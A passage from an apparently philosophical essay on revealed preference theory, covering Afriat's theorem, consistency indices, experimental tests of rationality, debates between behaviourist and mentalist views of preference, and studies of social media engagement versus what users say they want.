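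No utility function that gives higher numbers to larger bundles can fit these purchases. On Monday the buyer chose (1, 4), but he could have taken (4, 1) and spent the remaining €3 on another kilo of each, which would have given him (5, 2). If he was maximising utility, (1, 4) must be at least as good as (5, 2), which is better than (4, 1). On Tuesday he chose (4, 1) when he could have had (2, 5) for his €9, so (4, 1) must be at least as good as (2, 5), which is better than (1, 4). The two bundles he bought would each have to be better than the other, which is impossible.

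The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, so it can miss a cycle of preferences among three or more bundles. Suppose a man has €2 to spend each day and buys one piece of fruit.

| Day | Apple | Pear | Orange | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €2 | €1 | €3 | Apple |
| Tuesday | €3 | €2 | €1 | Pear |
| Wednesday | €1 | €3 | €2 | Orange |

No two of these purchases contradict each other. For instance, he bought the apple when he could have bought a pear, but he couldn't afford an apple when he bought the pear. Yet he has chosen an apple over a pear, a pear over an orange, and an orange over an apple.

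The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* catches such circles by following chains. One bundle is *revealed preferred* to another, without the word "directly", if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the one to the other. If a buyer takes bundle xⁱ at prices pⁱ and bundle xʲ at prices pʲ, the axiom is:

if xⁱ is revealed preferred to xʲ, then pʲ·xʲ ≤ pʲ·xⁱ.

Under the generalised axiom, a buyer never takes a bundle when a cheaper one ranks at least as high by his choices. The man with €2 breaks this rule on Wednesday. His earlier choices rank the apple above the pear and the pear above the orange, and so the apple above the orange, but he pays €2 for an orange when an apple costs €1. The generalised axiom is more lenient than the weak one in one respect, because it allows a buyer to like two bundles equally. Someone who takes different bundles on two days, at the same prices and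 the same total cost, therefore breaks only the weak axiom.

### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved which finite records of purchases can be described as maximising a utility function. They are the records that satisfy the generalised axiom. (Afriat used an equivalent condition, which Hal Varian later replaced with this one.) If the purchases satisfy it, there is a utility function u under which each bundle was at least as good as anything else the buyer could have afforded at the time:

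u(x) ≤ u(xⁱ) whenever pⁱ·x ≤ pⁱ·xⁱ.

Conversely, anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more will satisfy the axiom. The condition about wanting more is needed because a buyer who was indifferent between all bundles would maximise his utility whatever he bought.

The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose the buyer of rice and beans had made his two purchases the other way round, taking (4, 1) on Monday and (1, 4) on Tuesday. Each would have cost him €6 when the other cost €9, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and the axiom holds. Now give every bundle a utility equal to what it would cost at Monday's prices or at Tuesday's, whichever is less:

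u(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂).

The bundle (4, 1) has a utility of 6, the smaller of 6 and 9. Anything else he could have bought with €6 on Monday costs at most 6 at Monday's prices, so its utility cannot be higher. The same reasoning applies to Tuesday. Afriat's method builds a utility function like this for any consistent record, using one straight-line piece for each purchase and adjusting the pieces until they fit together.

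Afriat's function summarises what the buyer bought. It isn't meant to describe a calculation he makes, and many other functions would summarise his purchases equally well. The function is also always concave, which implies that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. Some people may dislike mixtures, but purchases at fixed prices can't reveal this. If any utility function that always favours more fits a record of such purchases, a concave one fits it too.

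### A score for inconsistency

The axiom gives only a pass or a fail, and a single slip is enough to fail. In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly someone fails, the *critical cost efficiency index*. The economist picks a number e between 0 and 1 and pretends that the buyer had only that fraction of what he actually spent. One bundle then counts as directly revealed preferred to another only if the other would have fitted within the reduced budget:

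e(pⁱ·xⁱ) ≥ pⁱ·xʲ.

As e falls, fewer comparisons count and the contradictions disappear. The index is the largest e at which none is left.

The original buyer of rice and beans spent €9 each day when the other bundle cost €6, so both comparisons count as long as 9e ≥ 6, or e ≥ 2/3. If e is above 2/3, he could have bought each bundle with money to spare when he chose the other, so his choices contradict each other. If e is exactly 2/3, he had just enough money for the other bundle each day, which the generalised axiom allows because he may like the two equally. His score is therefore 2/3.

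Economists often take such a score to mean that the buyer wasted part of his budget, in this case a third. He does seem open to exploitation. A trader who could buy at one day's prices and sell at the other's could get (1, 4) for €6 and sell it to him for €9, then do the same with (4, 1), and make €6 from the €18 he spends. But Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions this interpretation and shows that one person can score higher than another despite having less stable preferences.

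The index can rise even when a purchase remains just as wasteful, which is a reason for caution. Suppose (1, 4) would have cost €8.91 on Tuesday instead of €6. Cutting both budgets by just over 1 per cent would then make it unaffordable that day and remove the contradiction, so the index rises to 0.99. But on Monday he still spent €9 when €6 would have bought a bundle at least as good, judging by his own choice on Tuesday.

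### What people do in the tests

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such a test to 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel designed to represent the country's Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a straight line on a graph and clicked somewhere on it to divide points between a blue account and a red one. The line's slope, which changed from round to round, set the price of a point in one account in terms of points in the other. The computer then chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid one euro for every four points. Participants could avoid risk by splitting their points equally, or take a risk by putting more into the cheaper account.

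The average score was 0.881, which means that a typical participant's budgets would have to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove the contradictions. Only 22.8 per cent of participants had no contradictions, and 45.2 per cent scored above 0.95, a threshold that Varian suggested. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural threshold. On average, the largest consistent set of a person's choices contained more than 22 of the 25. Most people therefore come fairly close to maximising something, though few do so exactly.

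Consistency scores differed by age and education. Participants under 35 averaged 0.920 and those 65 or over averaged 0.843, while those with the most education averaged 0.899 and those with the least averaged 0.863. In an earlier laboratory experiment at Berkeley, 93 students and staff averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves. Results from students may therefore make people in general look more consistent than they are.

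Choi and colleagues also had wealth data for many of the households. Among households with similar income, education and family structure, those whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. But managing more wealth might also give people practice at such trade-offs, and a survey at one point in time cannot easily separate the two explanations. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, used an experiment to test a narrower question, whether a temporary shortage of money lowers the quality of people's choices. They randomly assigned low-income Americans to take a survey before or after payday and found no difference in the quality of their decisions.

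Choi and colleagues suggest several causes of inconsistency. A participant may click on the wrong point, miscalculate, or follow a rule of thumb, or her ranking may change with how she sees the problem. They describe low scores as a sign of poor decisions that people would not make if they had better skills. This goes beyond the view that preferences are patterns in choice. A choice can be a mistake only if it departs from something the person wanted, and on that view a person whose choices fit no ranking has no hidden ranking to depart from. An economist who holds the view strictly can say only how closely a utility function approximates the person's choices.

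### When passing means little

A good score is impressive only if a careless person would probably have scored worse. Suppose prices stay the same while a shopper's income rises every week. If she always spends her whole income, she can't break the axiom whatever she buys, because she couldn't have afforded this week's bundle last week. Yearly records of household spending can have the same weakness, because incomes often rise by more than relative prices change. An economist can find a contradiction only where budgets cross, so that each allows some purchases the other doesn't.

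Even when budget lines cross, random choices may rarely contradict each other. Suppose the buyer with €9 to spend on rice and beans has no preferences and picks a point at random on each day's budget line. The two lines cross at 3 kilos of each. His choices contradict each other only if he buys less than 3 kilos of rice on Monday and less than 3 kilos of beans on Tuesday. He could buy up to 9 kilos in each case, so each has a probability of one third, and both happen with a probability of one ninth. He would therefore pass the test eight times out of nine.

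Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987 measuring the power of a test by the proportion of random choosers who fail it. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers on the Dutch task. With 25 budgets there are 300 pairs that might conflict, and every simulated chooser broke the axiom at least once. Their average score was 0.659. Only about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants, so the participants' consistency was not due to chance.

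A random chooser is an easy opponent, however, so Choi and colleagues also simulated people who have a utility function but make errors. These choosers pick a point x with a probability proportional to

e^(γU(x)),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms, U(x) is the utility of the point and γ is their precision. At γ = 0 they choose at random, and as γ grows they settle on the best point. Comparing the real scores with simulations at several levels of precision gives a better idea of how careful the participants were than a comparison with pure chance.

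Even a powerful test places no limit on what people may want. A participant who puts every point into the blue account in every round gets a perfect score, because he maximises the number of blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay, so whenever blue was more expensive, he could have had more points in red for the same budget and at the same odds. Choi and colleagues found 29 people who almost always put everything into the same account. To detect such behaviour, they added a mirror image of every choice to each person's record, with the accounts and their prices swapped, and tested all 50 choices together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The mirror test is sensible, but it assumes that nobody has a reason to care about an account's colour. This is an assumption about what people want, and it doesn't follow from the axioms.

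### The case for economics without psychology

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend this view by arguing that economists and psychologists ask different questions, and so need different concepts and evidence. For example, an economist who wants to know how a petrol tax will change what people buy uses a utility function to organise what he knows about their purchases. The function isn't a claim about what happens in the brain, so a brain scan can't refute it, though further purchases can.

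Gul and Pesendorfer allow economists to take ideas from psychology, provided they judge the resulting models by how well these account for choices. Their argument protects economic models from one kind of refutation, but it gives no reason to ignore a psychological finding that would improve a forecast, such as a forecast of how people will respond to a tax unlike any they have faced before.

Ken Binmore, an economist and game theorist, is stricter about the language. In a passage from his *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Vredenburgh quotes, he describes a chooser called Pandora who takes b when she could have had a. On his account, we say that she prefers b, and assign it a larger number than a, because she took it. He calls it the "Causal Utility Fallacy" to say that she took b because its utility is higher, and he thinks it is wrong even to say that she took b because she prefers it. Binmore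 concludes that the theory is for predicting choices and doesn't explain them.

Many philosophers consider this a serious defect because, other things being equal, a theory that explains is better. Vredenburgh replies that patterns of choice can be causes. She understands a preference as a disposition to choose the same option in the same type of situation, and she doesn't require these dispositions to form a consistent ranking. She points out that someone who chooses cake over pie one day and pie over cake the next isn't obviously irrational.

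Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation (1971), in which dogs and cats live on a grid. A dog stays where it is if at least a fraction F of its neighbours are dogs, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty cell where this is true. The cats follow the same rule. When the two groups are about the same size, they stay mixed if F is below 1/3 and separate if it is above 1/3. They therefore separate even when F is 0.4, although each animal would accept six in ten of its neighbours being of the other kind.

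The model doesn't include the dogs' reasons for moving. One dog may hate cats, while another may enjoy a mixed street as long as some other dogs live there. If both stay and move under the same conditions, the town divides in the same way. Vredenburgh argues that the disposition to stay or move explains the division better than the motives do, because the result changes with the disposition but not with the motives behind it.

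She gives two more conditions under which dispositions explain behaviour well, and illustrates them with Herbert Simon's description of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is complicated, but most of the complication comes from the beach. The first condition is that an observer can't cleanly separate what comes from the agent from what comes from its surroundings. The second is that the surroundings constrain the agent so tightly that its psychology hardly matters, as when creditors and rivals force a firm to maximise its profit whatever its managers would like.

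I think Vredenburgh has shown that patterns of choice can explain things, but mostly things that groups do. She allows that a person's reasons often explain that person's choices better, because reasons also apply to options the person has never met. For example, we can't predict what Maria will do in a new kind of danger from her disposition to wear a harness. Motives can matter for groups too. A campaign against prejudice might change the behaviour of dogs that hate cats but have no effect on dogs that only fear being alone. In the earlier *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019), Vredenburgh argued instead that a theory can explain by unifying what it covers, without identifying causes. On that view, Afriat's utility function would also count as an explanation if it brought many purchases under one description.

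The philosopher and economist Don Ross connects the method with Dennett's intentional stance. In *The intentional stance and revealed preference* (2025), he argues that the stance provides the best defence of mainstream microeconomics, and that economics shows how the stance works as a basis for a science of behaviour. In *Two philosophical blind spots in the pedagogy of undergraduate economics* (2025), he says that observers attribute preferences and beliefs from outside, and that these are not representations inside the head. He adds that this is becoming the majority view among philosophers of cognitive science.

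Ross's version seems easier to defend than Binmore's, because it follows Dennett in counting preferences as real patterns. But Dennett's observer attributes beliefs along with wants, so the theory includes beliefs even if it leaves out psychology. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's chief objection to the whole approach is that preferences depend on beliefs, and Johanna Thoma has defended the approach in reply.

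### What the view declines to claim

Economists can hold this view without denying that people have minds. Gul and Pesendorfer leave thoughts and feelings to psychologists, and Ross denies only that preferences and beliefs are representations in the head. The view makes clear what an economist has measured, but it does so by leaving out people's reasons, which are much of what distinguishes a value from a preference.

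The view also makes only modest claims about what is good for people. *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021), a defence of Ross's philosophy of economics, holds that judging how rational people are in general is not economists' business and belongs to a philosophical tradition that goes back to Aristotle. On this account, the axioms test consistency in a technical sense, which nobody should expect to lead to a theory of how to live. Someone who accepts this should hesitate to call the high scorers in the Dutch experiment more rational, except in that technical sense.

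The same work holds that economists should advise governments and companies, leave personal life alone, and be concerned with welfare rather than well-being. Roughly, a policy improves people's welfare if it gives them more of what they would choose, and it improves their well-being if their lives go better. A price cut that helps a smoker buy more cigarettes, for example, improves the smoker's welfare but not their well-being.

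Even welfare in this narrower sense may need more than a record of choices. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, say that economists must give up naive notions of revealed preference when they evaluate risky choices, partly because people may judge a risk differently from experts. A family that turns down flood insurance may care little about losing the house, or may not know how often the river floods.

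## The view that choices are only evidence of preferences

An insurer who sees only that a family turned down a policy cannot tell why. According to the view philosophers call *mentalism*, every choice is ambiguous in this way. Mentalists think a preference is a state of mind that combines with a person's beliefs to cause choices, so a choice is evidence of a preference, much as a cough is evidence of an infection.

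A choice reveals a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believed. Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and drinks poison, when she is only asleep and he could have had her back by waiting. An observer who knew only what Romeo chose and what his alternatives were would conclude that he prefers death to a life with Juliet. In fact he would rather live with her than die, but he thought he was choosing between death and a life without her, and of those two he preferred death. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders had wrongly concluded from a reasonable wish for testable theories that economists must not mention subjective states.

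### Preferences as total evaluations

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman describes preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, whereas Maria can want both tea and coffee without ranking them. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. They are total because they include everything that affects the person's choice apart from beliefs and the limits on what the person can do. If Jill ranks two holidays only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would benefit her uncle, her ranking is partial. Her preference ranks them by everything she cares about.

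Hausman bases this definition on how economists use preferences. They assume that someone who knows what is available never picks an option when she prefers another. If her preferences left out her moral commitments, say, she might pick an option she ranked lower, and the assumption would fail. Erik Angner objected that people don't weigh as many considerations as this definition seems to require. Hausman agrees that they don't. Whether Jack prefers one scoop of ice cream or two depends on his dinner, his diet and the suit he is wearing, and nobody has ranked all such combinations. Hausman regards a complete ranking as an idealisation and allows that a total evaluation may rest on a whim.

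People also seem to have preferences about things they never choose. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives the example of what someone would do if he became emperor of Rome. In a game where Ann moves first and Bob's reply settles the outcome, Ann needs to know which of Bob's possible replies she would like best, although she never chooses among them. Similarly, a voter marks a ballot because of who she wants to win, but she doesn't choose the winner. If preferences were only patterns in actual choices, Ann would have no preferences about Bob's replies, and game theorists could not describe her situation. This objection seems decisive against the strictest version of revealed preference, but a less strict version, which counts what people *would* choose, can answer it.

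### Sen on commitment

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that a single preference ranking could play all the roles economists gave it. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy from commitment, using an example quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). If hearing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you feel better. If you feel no worse but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is commitment. Someone who acts from commitment may choose what is worse for her, so an economist can't infer her welfare from her choices.

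Economists use one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual behaviour. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes Sen's remark that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool", however consistent his choices are.

Hausman agrees with Sen that preferring something is different from believing it is better for oneself. For example, Abigail may want her party to win the Senate while knowing that the result won't affect her. But Sen describes a person who acts against her preference because of a commitment, while Hausman counts the commitment among the things that determine her preference.

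Suppose a customs officer earns €2,000 a month and turns down a bribe of €500. Sen would say that her honesty overrode her preference for the money, while Hausman would say that she preferred, all things considered, to stay honest. Both accounts predict the same behaviour. An economist can learn more by looking at how she responds to larger bribes. Guala, in *Preferences*, suggests that the main effect of a moral norm is to make behaviour less responsive to costs and benefits, and that the theory of choice fails to apply only where behaviour doesn't respond to them at all. If the officer gives in at €50,000, her behaviour does respond, and the economist can put a price on her honesty.

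Hausman's view is better for predicting what a person will do, because one ranking that includes everything is simpler than a preference and a commitment that compete. Sen's distinction between preference and commitment is more useful for measuring the person's values. Someone might refuse a €500 bribe because they think bribery is wrong, because they would feel guilty or because their supervisor is watching. A total ranking combines these reasons, and only the first is clearly a commitment to honesty.

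### The comparison with electrons

Preferences could still be something more than choices even if choices were the only evidence economists had. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare economists with archaeologists, who use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Similarly, physicists see only the trail of droplets that an electron leaves in a cloud chamber, but few people doubt that electrons exist.

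Dietrich and List argue as follows:

1. The best theories of economic decisions contain relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, researchers provisionally accept that whatever their best theories require is real, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

It follows that economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. Dietrich and List add that a state that motivates action plays the role of a preference, and that playing this role is at least a sign that the state is mental. They don't equate such states with brain processes, and they reject the attempt to replace economics with neuroscience.

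The argument is valid, but its second premise gives weaker support in economics than in physics. Physicists have measured the charge of the electron by several quite different methods and found the same value. An economist who fits a utility function to a list of purchases often has no other evidence, and many functions besides Afriat's would fit the same list. Someone may therefore accept the theory as a useful summary but doubt that its utility function describes anything in the shopper. Dietrich and List accept that choices alone often don't settle which explanation is correct, and recommend looking for other kinds of evidence.

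In an example from Sen, a guest at a dinner party is offered a large, a medium and a small apple and takes the medium one. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. At home he would take the largest. His choices at the party fit no ranking of the apples, since he picks the medium apple over the small one in one case and the small over the medium in the other. He is obviously avoiding the biggest apple on offer to be polite. But his choices would be the same whether he cares about politeness for its own sake or wants his hosts to think well of him.

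Dietrich and List think that there is a fact about which explanation of the guest's choice is right. The guest could tell us, if he is honest, and the explanations may predict different behaviour elsewhere. For example, if he wants only approval, he should take the largest apple when he is alone in his hosts' kitchen. The example makes a good case for collecting more evidence, but it is less effective against economists who study only choices, because what he does in the kitchen is also a choice.

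### Describing the options as the chooser sees them

Guala gives an example with the same structure as Romeo's. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best, but Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio and eats at Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed (falsely, in Hausman's version of the story). An economist who saw only their restaurant bills would conclude that they have the same preference.

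Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that such cases require only a "limited mentalism" about the options. She proposes that the economist describe the options as the person believes them to be, including any feature the person perceives that would change her choice. Tony believed he was choosing between Bella Napoli and somewhere other than Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't reveal how he ranks the two pizzerias. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and a life without Juliet, so his choice does reveal that he preferred death. On this view, the economist needs to know something about people's beliefs but doesn't have to say what motivates them.

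Hausman points out that, awkwardly, Tony and Vincent made different choices on this account even though they walked into the same restaurant, because Vincent chose Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Vesuvio and Tony chose it when he thought he couldn't. Nobody can see this difference by watching them, so the economist has to find out what each believes, and Hausman thinks this means relying implicitly on mental preferences. This is Davidson's circle of beliefs and wants again. Hausman acknowledges that Thoma could leave the attribution of beliefs to others. An economist could, for instance, ask Tony whether he thought Vesuvio was open.

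Hausman seems right that choices alone are not enough to identify preferences, and Thoma seems right that an economist can admit this and still define preferences by choices. But admitting it weakens the original appeal of revealed preference, which was that anyone could observe the data. An economist who needs to know how people saw their options can no longer rely only on records of what they bought.

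Thoma and Hausman also disagree about hypothetical choices involving something a person has never been offered. Thoma defines a preference as what a person does *or would* choose. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction. To say that someone would take toast over bran flakes is to say that she now has a disposition to take the toast if she believed both were available. He thinks such a disposition is a mental preference. This is true of people if any disposition that works through beliefs counts as mental. Thoma could accept this and still say that economists need to know only which choices the disposition produces.

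### Coffee before a meeting

Another of Thoma's arguments doesn't depend on false beliefs. A woman drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. No ranking of coffee and tea fits both days. An economist can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before a meeting". Thoma doubts that the woman has any attitude toward options like these, because on a quiet day she thinks only that coffee tastes good and doesn't think about meetings.

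Hausman replies that treating preferences as independent of context is an idealisation, which is harmless as long as the economist includes the features that matter for the purpose. He adds that choices have the same problem. The woman chose coffee one day and tea the next, and even an economist who has noted her meetings will be surprised when she drinks tea because of a sore throat.

In *Reply to Hausman*, Thoma (2023) agrees with Hausman about idealisation but says that the descriptions of options that make a person's choices consistent may not be the ones that person thinks in. An economist who insists on both consistent choices and descriptions the person thinks in may have to give one up. Thoma would first describe the options in whatever way captures the pattern of choices, then ask which mental states explain that pattern. She expects the explanation will usually involve attitudes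 to particular features of an option, such as its taste, rather than an evaluation of the whole.

Thoma has the stronger argument here. A supermarket might find that a shopper's purchases are consistent only if it treats "yoghurt on a Friday" as a separate good, and it would be strange to say she has an attitude to Friday yoghurt. But Thoma's proposal also supports the mentalist's main claim, because if the pattern of choices still needs a mental explanation, someone who has recorded the pattern has not yet found out what the shopper cares about.

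### Do the defences succeed?

Beck, another critic of revealed preference, thinks that none of the recent defences works. He begins with Thoma's view that the economist should include the meeting when describing the woman's options, because it changes what she drinks, and leave out the colour of the cup. The obvious explanation for this difference is that she cares about staying calm and doesn't care about the cup. Beck concludes that Thoma has brought motives back under another name.

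This objection seems too strong. An economist can discover that the meeting matters by telling the woman it is cancelled and watching her switch to coffee, even if he doesn't know why it matters, such as whether she was afraid of shaking hands or of talking too fast. Beck's objection is more convincing when no such experiment is possible, because the economist then has to guess which features matter, and he will probably do so by thinking about what she wants.

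Beck also asks what an economist claims when he assigns someone a utility function. Suppose he has observed the woman only on quiet days, when she always took coffee. A function that always ranks coffee above tea summarizes this record perfectly. But if the function is supposed to describe whatever produces her choices, it is wrong, because that mechanism also responds to meetings. On the mental interpretation, the economist's claim could therefore be false, and it could help explain her choices. This is an objection to identifying preferences with recorded choices. Thoma can agree that the function is wrong, because on her definition it matters what the woman would have drunk before a meeting.

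Vredenburgh calls the final objection the no self-explanation objection. If preferring coffee is just choosing it, then saying that the woman chose coffee because she preferred it only means that she chose it because she chose it. Some defenders reply that one choice can help explain another. Economists usually assume that someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss that might win her coffee to one that might win her tea, so if the first choice had been different, the second would have been too. Beck asks us to imagine changing only the first choice. If someone jogs her elbow so that she picks up the tea by accident, she will presumably still choose the coin toss that offers coffee. Both choices have a common cause in her, and changing one choice doesn't change that cause.

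A defender can say that the cause is her disposition to choose coffee, which the jogged elbow didn't affect. Beck answers that this hardly differs from functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, however the brain carries it out. He seems right, since both sides now believe that something in the woman links her choices, and they disagree mainly about whether to call it mental.

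### Dispositions with different causes

Guala thinks economists have good reasons to avoid calling it mental. He defines preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. In his notation,

C [+ causal basis] → B,

where C is the set of circumstances, including what the agent believes, and B is the behaviour. The brackets mean that an economist can use the disposition without knowing what connects the two. In the same way, we can know that a vase is fragile, and handle it carefully, without knowing the physics of how it would break.

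The mental process behind a preference can vary even within one person. Guala gives the example of Tony, who once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offered it to him, he felt nauseated and refused. The time after that, he felt fine but remembered the illness and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala says that Tony had the same preference throughout, though three different processes produced it.

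The connection may also be something other than psychology. Suppose three members of a hiring committee rank the candidates as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| B | Brown | Smith | Jones |
| C | Jones | Brown | Smith |

If the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form a circle, although every member has a consistent ranking. A single person can produce the same circle if she compares three cars in pairs and always picks the one that is better on two of comfort, speed and price. Guala recommends "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but only a new voting rule would help the committee.

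Hausman accepts that committees, other animals and robots may have preferences in this sense, and limits his own account to people. This seems right. Guala has shown that preferences in general need not be mental, but he agrees that in people their basis is mostly psychological. Anyone who wants to measure human values will also find it hard to ignore the parts that Guala puts in brackets. Tony's refusal shows that he values his health if he has thought about it, but shows much less if it is only a habit.

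### Changing what people know

If a preference is separate from the beliefs it combines with, it should still predict choices when those beliefs change. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, and this choice fits equally well with his preferring a life with her to death and with his preferring death. The two accounts differ in what they predict he would do if he heard that she was asleep. He would put down the poison if he preferred a life with her, but drink it anyway if he preferred death.

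*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) applies similar reasoning to a gambler. After a run of heads she bets on tails, although this bet pays less. An economist could still treat her as rational by supposing that she enjoys betting on a change. More plausibly, she values money the same however the coin lands and falsely believes that tails is "due". This belief would also explain what she does in other situations. An economist could check by convincing her that past flips don't affect the next one. She should then take the bet that pays more, unless she really does enjoy betting on a change.

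Researchers can also measure beliefs and preferences together by varying the information people are given. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* uses hypothetical choices to study what parents in Rajasthan believe about how a girl's education, her age at marriage and the quality of her match are connected. It varies how much information the questions give about the future. When a question states how good the match will be, the parents' answer depends on what they want, but when it doesn't, their answer also depends on the match they expect.

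Suppose, with invented figures, that parents would pay 10,000 rupees for two more years of school if schooling made no difference to the match, and 50,000 rupees for a good match instead of a poor one. If they would pay 25,000 rupees for the schooling when the question doesn't mention the match, the other 15,000 must come from a belief that schooling helps. They must think that it raises the chance of a good match by

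(25,000 − 10,000) ÷ 50,000 = 0.3,

or 30 percentage points, assuming that they value a chance of a good match in proportion to its size.

This method is probably the best answer to Davidson's circle, because it uses several choices to separate beliefs from preferences, which a single choice can't do. It assumes that new information changes only what people believe. That is reasonable for information about a coin, but a man who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse may have learned a fact or changed what he wants. The method also assumes that people have settled preferences that a question can reveal, and that their hypothetical answers match what they would do.

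### When people use what they say they don't want

A person can also choose what she wouldn't choose on reflection even when she knows all the relevant facts, as many people do on their phones late at night. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models such a user as having two systems. One acts on impulse and takes the next video whenever it is tempting enough. The other weighs the video against better uses of her time, but it determines her choice only when the impulse is absent.

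In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of the first ten videos is worth one unit to her, after allowing for her time, and each later one leaves her one unit worse off. She would like to stop after the tenth, but before each further video there is a probability p that impulse keeps her watching. On average, she watches p/(1 − p) extra videos.

| Pull of the next video (p) | Videos watched | Value to her |
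|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that judged its success by viewing time would prefer the last row, even though she would have been better off never opening the app. But if it offered more videos like the first ten, or made those ten more interesting, her viewing time and her benefit would both rise. The platform can't tell from viewing time alone which kind of change it has made. It may find out only when she deletes the app because she expects to waste an evening on it.

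The model shows that more use *can* mean less value when value is measured by the reflective system's judgment. It does not establish whether that judgment should count for her welfare.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues looked for a gap between what Twitter users engage with and what they want to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had selected for each user, along with the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm favoured tweets it predicted users would engage with, for example by liking or replying. The users then rated the tweets, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

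Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent showed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Participants said that the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred its tweets overall, but not its political ones. So the algorithm served people's stated wishes to some extent, but failed on the tweets where anger is most likely to provoke a reply.

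A man who replies furiously to a tweet has chosen replying over leaving it unanswered, but he never had the option of not seeing it. His reply is poor evidence that he wants more such tweets, even if preferences are nothing but choices. Part of the apparent gap between what these users preferred in their actions and what they said they preferred may therefore come from Twitter's misreading of the choices it recorded. Thoma's advice to describe the options as the user sees them would help to avoid this.

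In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues offered people an option they normally lack, which was to have everyone leave a social media platform together. More than 1,000 American college students stated, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. If other students stayed on, users asked for $59 on average to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But on average they were willing to pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

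The students' answers are consistent. A student can prefer being on TikTok to being the only one off it, and prefer most of all that nobody is on it. Ordinary use reveals only the first of these preferences, because no student can take everyone else off the platform. An economist who saw only the first pair of figures would therefore conclude that the platforms are worth a good deal to their users. Like Hausman's example of elections, the experiment shows that a record of choices can miss a lot when the option people like best isn't on offer, and it measures the gap in dollars. It doesn't show that choices are misleading in general, since the second pair of figures also comes from choices.

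What people say about themselves can be just as misleading. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, the feed contained less anger and hostility but leaned further towards views they already held. People may also describe the person they would like to be. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines a man who talks at length about his love of classical music, but whose Spotify account records 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Most of us would trust the account over the man. We might believe him again if we learned that his daughter also used it, or that he played Swift while cooking and went to a concert hall every week.

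## The view that the choice of criteria makes the result subjective

To decide whether to believe the man or his Spotify account, we need a standard for judging which is better evidence of his taste. People who hold the fourth view think that observation can't supply this standard. An investigator has to choose one, and they conclude that whatever she measures with it is partly subjective. The argument runs as follows:

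1. To measure what someone values, an investigator needs a rule that links something she can record, such as hours of listening, to the value.
2. She could check the rule only by comparing its results with what the person really values, which is what she is trying to find out.
3. So she has to choose the rule without checking it.
4. Her choice reflects her own interests.
5. So the result reflects her interests too.

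Suppose a woman spends ten hours a week on a social media feed, which she rates 3 out of 10, and two hours with friends, which she rates 9. An investigator could rank the two activities by any of these rules:

| Rule | Feed | Friends | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
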